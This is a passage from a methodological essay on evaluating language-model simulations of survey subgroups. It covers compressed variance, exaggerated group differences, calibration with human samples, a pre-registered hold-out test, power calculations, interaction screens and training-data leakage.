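| The model's mistake | Prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
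| Exaggerates both differences | 64% | 6 |
| Uses only A (collapse) | 69% | 11 |
| Exaggerates only A's difference | 73% | 15 |
| Exaggerates A's difference and uses only A | 84% | 26 |

When the model exaggerates both groups equally, much of the error cancels because A is above the population figure and B is below it. If B were 11 points above the population figure instead, the errors would add together. The true figure would then be 80 percent and the exaggerated sum 104 percent, which is impossible.

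Equal exaggeration is also unlikely for Black Republicans, since GPT-4o-mini exaggerated party but not race. The errors are largest when caricature and collapse occur together. The model then predicts Black Republicans' opinions as if they were unusually typical Republicans.

Compression is harmful even if the model identifies the majority answer correctly. If the real subgroup splits 58–42 and every simulated member gives the majority answer, the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions is 0.42. The missing 42 percent may include the people with the most unusual combinations of reasons.

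Compressing the variation within a component group can also erase the differences between a subgroup and the rest of that group. The differences between Black Republicans and other Republicans are part of the variation among Republicans, so a model that makes all Republicans nearly alike is likely to lose them.

Checking for these faults against real subgroups requires correcting for sampling error. If the variance within subgroups is 0.90 and each has 30 respondents, sampling error adds an average of 0.90/30 = 0.03 to the observed variance between subgroup means, so a true variance of 0.10 looks like 0.13. In a simulation with thousands of answers per subgroup, sampling error adds almost nothing. Without the correction, a mildly caricatured simulation could look accurate.

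### Asking for distributions

Several simple remedies for compressed variance have failed. Özkan found that raising the temperature left the standard deviation at about half the real one, and adding a backstory shrank it further. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that running the same persona repeatedly produced only 12 percent as much variation as the persona leaves unexplained in real people.

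Asking for a distribution works better, reducing the total variation distance by 0.07 to 0.10 in Özkan's three models. To correct the excess dispersion, Özkan narrowed the predicted distribution without changing its mean. This brought the standard deviation down to 1.11 times the real value and improved the fit slightly. Sharpening the distribution instead made the fit worse because it moved the mean.

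Chen and colleagues also found that asking models for distributions brought national results much closer to the real ones. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average divergence on the US survey fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But the models still exaggerated the influence of demographic attributes. The median excess in the share that attributes explain rose from 8 to 10 points in Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 5 to 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, often could not follow the format, and 85 percent of its distributions for the world survey were invalid.

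Memorization may explain why predictions of national results improve so much more than predictions of group differences. For a past Turkish election, Özkan's predicted vote shares were closer to the official result than the survey respondents' own reports were, which suggests that the model had memorized the result. The model's predictions of subgroups' survey answers were less accurate than using the national figure for every subgroup.

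### Calibrating on the component groups

A researcher who knows the real answers of the component groups can measure a model's faults there and correct the subgroup's prediction accordingly.

Dispersion may be the easier part to correct, because Powdthavee's models compressed all income groups by roughly similar proportions. Multiplying Sonnet 5's standard deviations by 2.4 would make their average match the real one. The poorest group's standard deviation would go from 55 percent too small to about 9 percent too large, and the richest group's from 50 percent too small to about 22 percent too large. This factor comes from real answers to the same question, and a factor from another question might fit less well.

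Correcting exaggerated differences requires a separate factor for each attribute and question, because models exaggerate some differences and shrink others. In the last row of the table above, the model predicted 84 percent, which is 34 points from 50 percent. If a researcher knows that the model exaggerates A's difference by a factor of 1.8, they can divide the 34 points by 1.8 to get 19 points and a corrected prediction of 69 percent. This removes the caricature but leaves the 11-point error from collapse.

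Someone with these data could also skip the model and add the component groups' real differences, which gives 58 percent. So calibration is worthwhile only if the model contributes something the additive rule lacks, such as a real interaction. The same is true of training on real answers, as in PARADE.

### Correcting with a small human sample

If a few people from the subgroup are available, their answers can correct the simulation statistically. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this with 100 human answers per question. Their estimate is

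λ × (average simulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer among the people sampled).

With λ = 1, the estimate is the simulated average minus the model's error on the people in the sample. For instance, if 84 percent of simulated people say yes, and the model predicted 83 percent for the sampled people but only 60 percent of them said yes, the estimate is 84 − (83 − 60) = 61 percent. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human answers. Krsteski and colleagues choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

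They tested the method on daily calorie intake and on two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. Simulation alone missed the true average by 35 to 86 percent, depending on how they produced the answers. The tuned correction reduced the error to between 2.8 and 5.4 percent.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the 100 people rather than the model. The true average on the living standards question is 3.16. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of 100 people would typically miss by about 0.1 points, or 3 percent, without any simulation.

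Krsteski and colleagues also report that using the simulation with the tuned correction increased the effective sample size by 1.3 to 6.9 percent on average, so 100 people were as informative as 101 to 107 would be without the simulation. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

The small gain is what one would expect from the weak match between simulated and real individuals. If simulated answers are unlimited and have a correlation of r with real ones, the largest possible gain is

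r² / (1 − r²).

At the average correlation of 0.20 in the digital-twin study, the correction increases the effective sample by about 4 percent. Doubling the effective sample would require a correlation of 0.71. A model can make this correction more useful only by predicting differences between people within the group, which compression removes.

For a survey with thirty Black Republicans, a gain of 7 percent would be equivalent to adding about two respondents and would reduce the margin of error from 18 to about 17 points. The correction also applies only to the estimated average, not to the simulated answers, so a researcher who used those answers to study why Black Republicans disagree would still be working with compressed or exaggerated data.

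Researchers have no answers from an unseen subgroup to correct the model's predictions with. They would have to infer its error for Black Republicans, for example, from its errors for Republicans and for Black Americans. Because of collapse, the subgroup's error usually isn't the sum of those two errors.

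## A test that separates composing reasons from recombining frequencies

Where subgroups are additive, a hold-out test can't separate a model that combines reasons from one that only adds frequencies, because both predict the same figure. Most subgroups seem to be additive, since Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that Pew's real subgroups nearly are. In the worked example, if the effects of the two reasons simply add, combining the reasons predicts that 59 percent of the intersection will say yes, and the additive rule predicts 61.5 percent. Distinguishing these predictions would take about 3,000 members of the subgroup. If reason 2 defeats reason 1, the predictions are 47 and 58 percent, and about 160 people are enough.

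The test should therefore use questions on which reasons predict a clear departure from the additive rule, and researchers have to choose those questions before they see the subgroup's answers. With thirty respondents, sampling error alone would put the observed share at least 10 points from a correct additive prediction on about 27 of 100 questions. A researcher who saw those departures first could probably think of a reason for most of them.

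Nobody appears to have run this full test. The design below combines separately published parts, and its numbers come from the constructed example.

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tested nine models against expectations set in advance. Each model rated, as a man or as a woman, how harmful various claims were. The ratings were expected to differ between men and women on claims about abortion and to agree on trivial claims such as "A circle is round." No model met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 put the two sexes 3.42 points apart on abortion but also 0.45 points apart on the trivial claims, while GPT-4 showed almost no difference on either. A test of subgroups likewise needs some questions on which the reasons predict no interaction. Otherwise a model could pass by predicting interactions everywhere.

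### The procedure

1. Choose several pairs of groups and, for each pair, write questions that no published poll has asked.
2. Survey people who belong to only one group of a pair, and people who belong to neither. Ask everyone for an answer and for the reasons behind it, then estimate how often people with each reason profile say yes.
3. Predict the subgroup's answers from these figures with the weighted average over reason profiles. Keep the questions on which the result departs clearly from the additive rule, and some on which it does not.
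4. Remove every profile that contains the pair from the model's training data. For Black Republicans and the seven Pew attributes, this means removing 1,200 of the 21,600 profiles.
5. Compute the baselines, which are the additive rule, a multilevel regression and the weighted average from step 3, and publish them.
6. Run the model with answers only, with answers and reasons, with reasons swapped for those of other groups, and with one reason removed. Publish these predictions too.
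7. Survey the subgroup and score every prediction against its answers.

Step 2 needs people outside the subgroup who hold both reasons. In the worked example, 1,000 people from each component group would include about 130 of them. That is enough to estimate the share who answer yes to within about 7 points. An error of that size would change the prediction for the intersection by only 2 points, because 30 percent of its members hold both reasons.

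The subgroup's mix of reasons is harder to infer. Even if only the overlap between the two reasons is unknown, the yes-share could be anywhere from 39 to 55 percent, but that whole range is below the additive rule's 58 percent. The direction of a departure from that rule is therefore easier to predict than its size, and the researchers should state in the published prediction which of the two they are confident about.

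Researchers also have to compute the additive baseline without the subgroup's data. They can add the yes-shares of people only in A and people only in B, then subtract the yes-share of people in neither, as the regression did in the earlier example of overlapping groups. The multilevel regression should use every cell except the subgroup's, including any related cells that could reveal an interaction.

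The weighted average from step 3 is both a way to choose questions and a baseline that uses people's reasons but no language model. If a language model given the same reasons predicts no better than this average, the reasons are useful but the model adds nothing to them.

### What the model should do when its reasons change

Comparing the model's predictions with and without reasons shows whether the reasons help but not how, since a longer prompt can change a model's answers in many ways. Swapping and removing reasons are meant to rule out some of these other effects. The table gives the expected predictions for the worked example.

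| What the model receives | If it combines reasons | If it adds frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 58% | 58% |
| Answers and reasons | 47% | 58% |
| Answers, and the reasons of two other groups | 69% | 58% |
| Answers and reasons, without reason 1 | 35% | 58% |
| Answers and reasons, without reason 2 | 74% | 58% |

For the third row, we assume two other groups in which 60 percent hold reason 1 and 10 percent hold reason 2. Swapping the reasons between A and B would be a weaker control, because the model would still receive both reasons and might combine them as before and predict 47 percent.

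The last two rows show the weighted average if nobody holds the missing reason. A model's prediction may not change that much. If only 39 percent of B say yes but the model finds no reason against the policy, it could reasonably infer that one is missing. Deleting reason 2 should still raise its prediction, and deleting reason 1 should lower it. Deleting an irrelevant passage of the same length should have little effect.

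Suppose 47 percent of the real subgroup say yes. If the model predicts close to that figure only when it has the right reasons, and its predictions move as expected when the reasons change, the best explanation is that it combines the reasons. If other groups' reasons help just as much, the content of the reasons probably doesn't matter. If only the right reasons help but removing reason 2 doesn't change the prediction, the reasons may have improved the model's estimates for each component group without affecting how it combines the two groups.

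If a model predicts 47 percent from answers alone, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have learned the interaction from other subgroups' frequencies, memorized this subgroup's opinion from its training text, or generated suitable reasons itself.

If a model predicts 47 percent and responds to each change in the prompt as expected, it has combined the reasons. Its prediction is still wrong if 58 percent of the real subgroup say yes. The prompt changes only show how the model reaches its prediction, so the subgroup's answers are needed to find out whether that method works.

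Another check needs no answers from the subgroup. The share of yes answers a model predicts for all of A should be a weighted average of the shares it predicts for the intersection and for the rest of A. Neumann and colleagues tested a weaker version of this by checking whether a model's figure for the average person fell between its figures for men and women. Of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt they tried, only 12 gave results compatible with the average falling in between on at least 80 percent of claims.

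### How many people the test needs

The simplest score is the baseline's squared error minus the model's. Sampling noise adds the same expected amount to both, so it cancels on average. With thirty respondents and an evenly split question, the noise adds 83 squared points. The additive rule's expected squared error is then 11² + 83 = 204, and the correct prediction's is 83. The difference is 121, the same as it would be with 3,000 respondents.

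Noise still makes any single result uncertain. If the additive rule predicts 58 percent and the true share is 47 percent, detecting the 11-point difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level takes about 160 people. That sample gives a standard error of about 3.9 points, and a test with this power can detect a difference of 2.8 standard errors. With 30 people, the standard error is about 9 points, and the test would reject the additive rule's prediction less than a quarter of the time.

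A sample of 160 people, more than five times the number of Black Republicans in a typical Pew wave, may still be too small, because the calculation treats the additive prediction as exact when it is also estimated from a survey. If researchers have 1,000 people from A alone, 1,000 from B alone and 1,000 from neither, the prediction has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and they need about 300 people from the subgroup. Larger samples of the component groups would reduce that number, and those groups are much easier to recruit from than the subgroup.

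These sample sizes are for showing that the additive rule is wrong. Showing that the model is more accurate takes a larger sample, because we must show that the true share is below 52.5 percent, the midpoint of the two predictions. If the true share is 47 percent, it is 5.5 points from the midpoint, half its distance from the additive prediction. Halving the distance quadruples the required sample to about 650, even if the baseline is known exactly.

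### Pooling across questions

Researchers can reduce the noise by asking the same people several questions and averaging the departures from the additive rule, counting each as positive if it goes in the predicted direction. For K questions and thirty people, the standard error in points is

9.1 × √((1 + (K − 1) × r) / K),

where r is the average correlation between people's answers, after reversing the answers to questions with a predicted downward departure.

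| Average correlation | 1 question | 6 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

If answers to different questions are uncorrelated, six questions bring the standard error below the required 3.9 points. At a correlation of 0.1, researchers need eleven questions. At 0.2, the error is at least 4.1 points however many questions they ask, because the same thirty people may be unusual in the same way on all of them. A correlation of 0.2 is realistic for related questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.22 for 263 people who answered 68 questionnaire items.

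Choosing questions with predicted departures in both directions can avoid much of this problem. Suppose that yes answers to any two questions have a correlation of 0.2, and that the reasons predict an upward departure on three questions and a downward one on three others. If the thirty people happen to say yes unusually often, the score rises on the first three questions and falls on the other three. Because the correlations are equal, these shared effects cancel, and the standard error for six questions is 3.3 points instead of 5.3. Real correlations are uneven, so the effects would cancel only partly.

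Pooling also assumes that the predicted departures are of similar size, or that researchers give larger ones more weight. If the departures average 5 points instead of 11, thirty people would have to answer about 27 questions, even if their answers were uncorrelated. A pooled result applies to the set of questions as a whole, so it could show that reasons tend to predict departures without showing that they did so on vouchers or policing.

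Adding pairs of groups helps more than adding questions because it brings in new people. Six pairs with thirty members each provide up to 180 respondents. Researchers would then have to assume that reasons predict opinions about equally well for all six pairs.

### Finding real interactions without false alarms

Step 7 measures the departures from the additive rule that reasons predicted, but the subgroup may also have departures that no reason predicted. Searching a whole survey for such interactions would show how many the reasons missed, but it would also produce false alarms. If none of 738 subgroups had an interaction, testing each at the 5 percent level would still flag about 37.

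Rahul and colleagues developed a screen for this kind of search in their audit of language models. Such audits usually flag a subgroup if its answers are farther from a reference, such as the population average, than those for either of its attributes alone. But a subgroup often meets this criterion even when the effects of its two attributes simply add, as in the earlier example of the Muslim woman. If both attributes shift the answers by the same distance, the subgroup meets it whenever the angle between the shifts is less than 120 degrees.

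The screen fits a regression with every attribute but no interactions, then averages the regression's errors within each subgroup. The size of that average is the distance between the subgroup's answers and the additive prediction. To estimate how large these distances could be by chance, the screen randomly flips the signs of individual people's errors, adds them back to the predictions and repeats the analysis, 2,000 times in all. The flips cancel any interaction but keep each attribute's separate effect. After adjusting for subgroup size, the screen records the largest distance in each artificial dataset and flags a real subgroup only if its distance exceeds 95 percent of these maxima.

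On synthetic data without interactions, the usual criterion flagged 66.1 false subgroups per dataset and the screen flagged 0.09. When Rahul and colleagues added interactions, the screen recovered 84 percent of them. The usual criterion recovered 32 percent, even when it used the screen's better significance test.

Real survey interactions would be harder to find. The planted ones were up to one standard deviation of the individual errors, while 11 points on a yes-or-no question is about 0.22 standard deviations. At a planted size of 0.4 standard deviations, the screen recovered 38 or 53 percent, depending on the interaction's direction. The planted interactions were also in large subgroups. Each subgroup combined one of three gender identities with one of four sexual orientations and had about 830 of the 10,000 personas. The screen requires at least 50 members, so it would exclude the thirty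 Black Republicans in a Pew wave.

Rounded answers weaken the screen's error control. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2, two attributes each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 are recorded as 3. With one attribute, the score is 2.4 and the answer is 2. With both, the score is 2.6 and the answer is 3. The answers contain an interaction even though the underlying effects only add. On rounded data, the screen produced a false alarm in 20 percent of datasets instead of the intended 5 percent, or in 40 percent counting the interactions that rounding creates. MAIHDA produced a false alarm in 97 percent of datasets. Rahul and colleagues used four- and five-point scales, and a yes-or-no question is coarser still. They advise checking individual findings with an ordinal model, which treats answers as ordered categories instead of numbers.

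Rahul and colleagues applied the screen only to how models rate personas, and they leave human answers to future work. Thirteen open models rated the personality and mood of 10,000 invented Indian personas, and the screen flagged 3.0 percent of subgroups on average. That rate doesn't measure how often identities interact in human opinion. With a fresh set of personas, the screen flagged about half of those subgroups again. A survey researcher should therefore search for interactions in one half of the respondents and measure them in the other half.

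### Correlations among a group's answers

A reason usually affects more than one opinion. Someone who wants less government may oppose both a new tax and a new school programme, so a model that gets people's reasons right should also reproduce which answers go together. Training on one question at a time won't teach it this, because isolated questions contain no information about which answers occur together (*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, 2026).

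A model can answer separate questions accurately and still get the correlations between them wrong. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares persona prompting with a small model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. Fine-tuning gave more accurate answers to World Values Survey questions for most of the ten groups tested. But the correlations between its answers to different questions matched the real ones only moderately (r = 0.59), and no better than those from persona prompting (r = 0.63). Two random halves of the real data agreed almost perfectly. These correlations come from the averages of the ten groups, so they show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, not whether individuals do.

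In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of individual Lithuanian employees and had the models fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 on their similarity to human data, including correlations. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula fitted only to other employees' answers scored 0.82. This statistical method generates random respondents by copying how often real people give each answer and how strongly their answers correlate.

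*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports similar evidence. It measures how well a set of simulated respondents covers the real ones, and every language model tested did worse than a Gaussian copula. The failure did not show up in scores for individual questions.

A copula can reproduce correlations without using reasons, so reproducing them doesn't show that a model uses reasons. A failure to reproduce them is more informative, particularly if the pattern is wrong. In *Probable but Not Valid*, people's answers correlated more strongly within a subscale (a set of items on one theme) than between subscales, by 0.16 on average. For most of the systems tested, which the study calls decision models, the average correlation was close to the human level, but the answers followed one general direction instead of the separate themes. A model with that fault could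 hardly represent two reasons that favor opposite answers.

Researchers can only check a small subgroup's correlations together, because with thirty respondents a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.19, almost as large as the average correlation among the 263 people mentioned above.

### Predicting one survey from another

A reason should also help to predict answers in a different survey. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, although both sets of questions came from the same Taiwanese election survey. They gave three open models a respondent's demographic details and 28 answers, along with national response frequencies, and had the models predict the respondent's answers to 14 other questions.

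The best model was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard machine learning method trained on about 960 other respondents, reached 58.3 percent. Its lead was largest on the question of whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where it scored 56 percent and the models averaged 23 percent.

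These predictions were for people whose other answers the models had. For an unseen subgroup, researchers would give the model the component groups' answers and reasons from one survey, then score its predictions of the subgroup's answers to new questions in another. The two surveys would use different samples and wordings, so a quirk of the first would be unlikely to help the model predict answers in the second. Opinions can also change between surveys, so the baselines, like the model, would have to predict from the first survey.

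A frequency model can also do well on this check. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) trained a simple neural network on one large US survey, adjusted it to a second, and then used it to predict answers in a later survey or in data left out of training. The network used demographic and ideological variables but no stated reasons, and it was more accurate than respondents simulated by a language model.

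### Leakage from published polls

A model might also predict a subgroup's opinion correctly because that opinion was reported in its training data. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, whose training data extend to October 2023, on a US survey from 2022. The paper considers it unlikely that the training data included the survey's results by group but cannot rule it out.

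Published tables of single groups' answers do little harm in this design, because the model receives those answers anyway. Text about the subgroup itself, such as a magazine article on what Black Republicans think of school vouchers, is a greater risk. Asking about invented policies reduces this risk, especially if the details matter. For example, nobody can have published the subgroup's opinion of a fictional town's plan to close its high street to all cars except those of disabled drivers. Surveying the subgroup after the model's training has ended also helps.

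Checking whether a model can recite the questionnaire is not enough, because a model can know what a group thinks without having memorised any question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models recalled at most 4.7 percent of items word for word, and that recall was unrelated to how well they simulated people.

The reasons researchers collect can also leak information. If a white Republican explains a view by writing about what Black Republicans want, the model can repeat that opinion instead of predicting it. Researchers should count such remarks and remove them before running the model.

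### Whether frequencies could be enough

A frequency model flexible enough to learn interactions might pass the main test without using any reasons. Suppose it was trained on dozens of other pairs, and in most of them the subgroup was closer to the component group that opposed a spending proposal. It could apply that pattern to Black Republicans and predict 47 percent.

This objection is serious because the copula, the random forest and the small neural network all had strong results. The baselines should include the best frequency model available, trained on the same answers as the language model. If it predicts the subgroup's opinions as well as the language model does with reasons, stated reasons are unnecessary for that prediction, even if the language model uses them.

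The distinction between composing reasons and recombining frequencies becomes less clear as surveys ask more questions. Wanting less government is a reason to support vouchers and also an answer to a common survey question. A frequency model trained on enough answers would have many of people's reasons in its data, and might learn how they combine.

Researchers could get a sharper comparison by changing the policy. They could show a random half of the subgroup the original policy and the other half a version that removes the grounds for reason 2, as the exemption did for disabled drivers. In the worked example, 47 percent would say yes to the original and 74 percent to the new version. Detecting this 27-point difference with 80 percent power takes about 100 people, split evenly between the two versions.

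Researchers would have to withhold the component groups' answers to the new version from every model, because even the additive rule would predict 72 percent if given them. Without those answers, a frequency model has no basis for changing its prediction unless it has seen similar changes to other policies. A language model could still predict the change from reasons it has read in ordinary text, so researchers should also have it predict answers to both versions without the collected reasons. If these predictions are as accurate as those made with the reasons, the model can reason about the subgroup without its component groups' own explanations.
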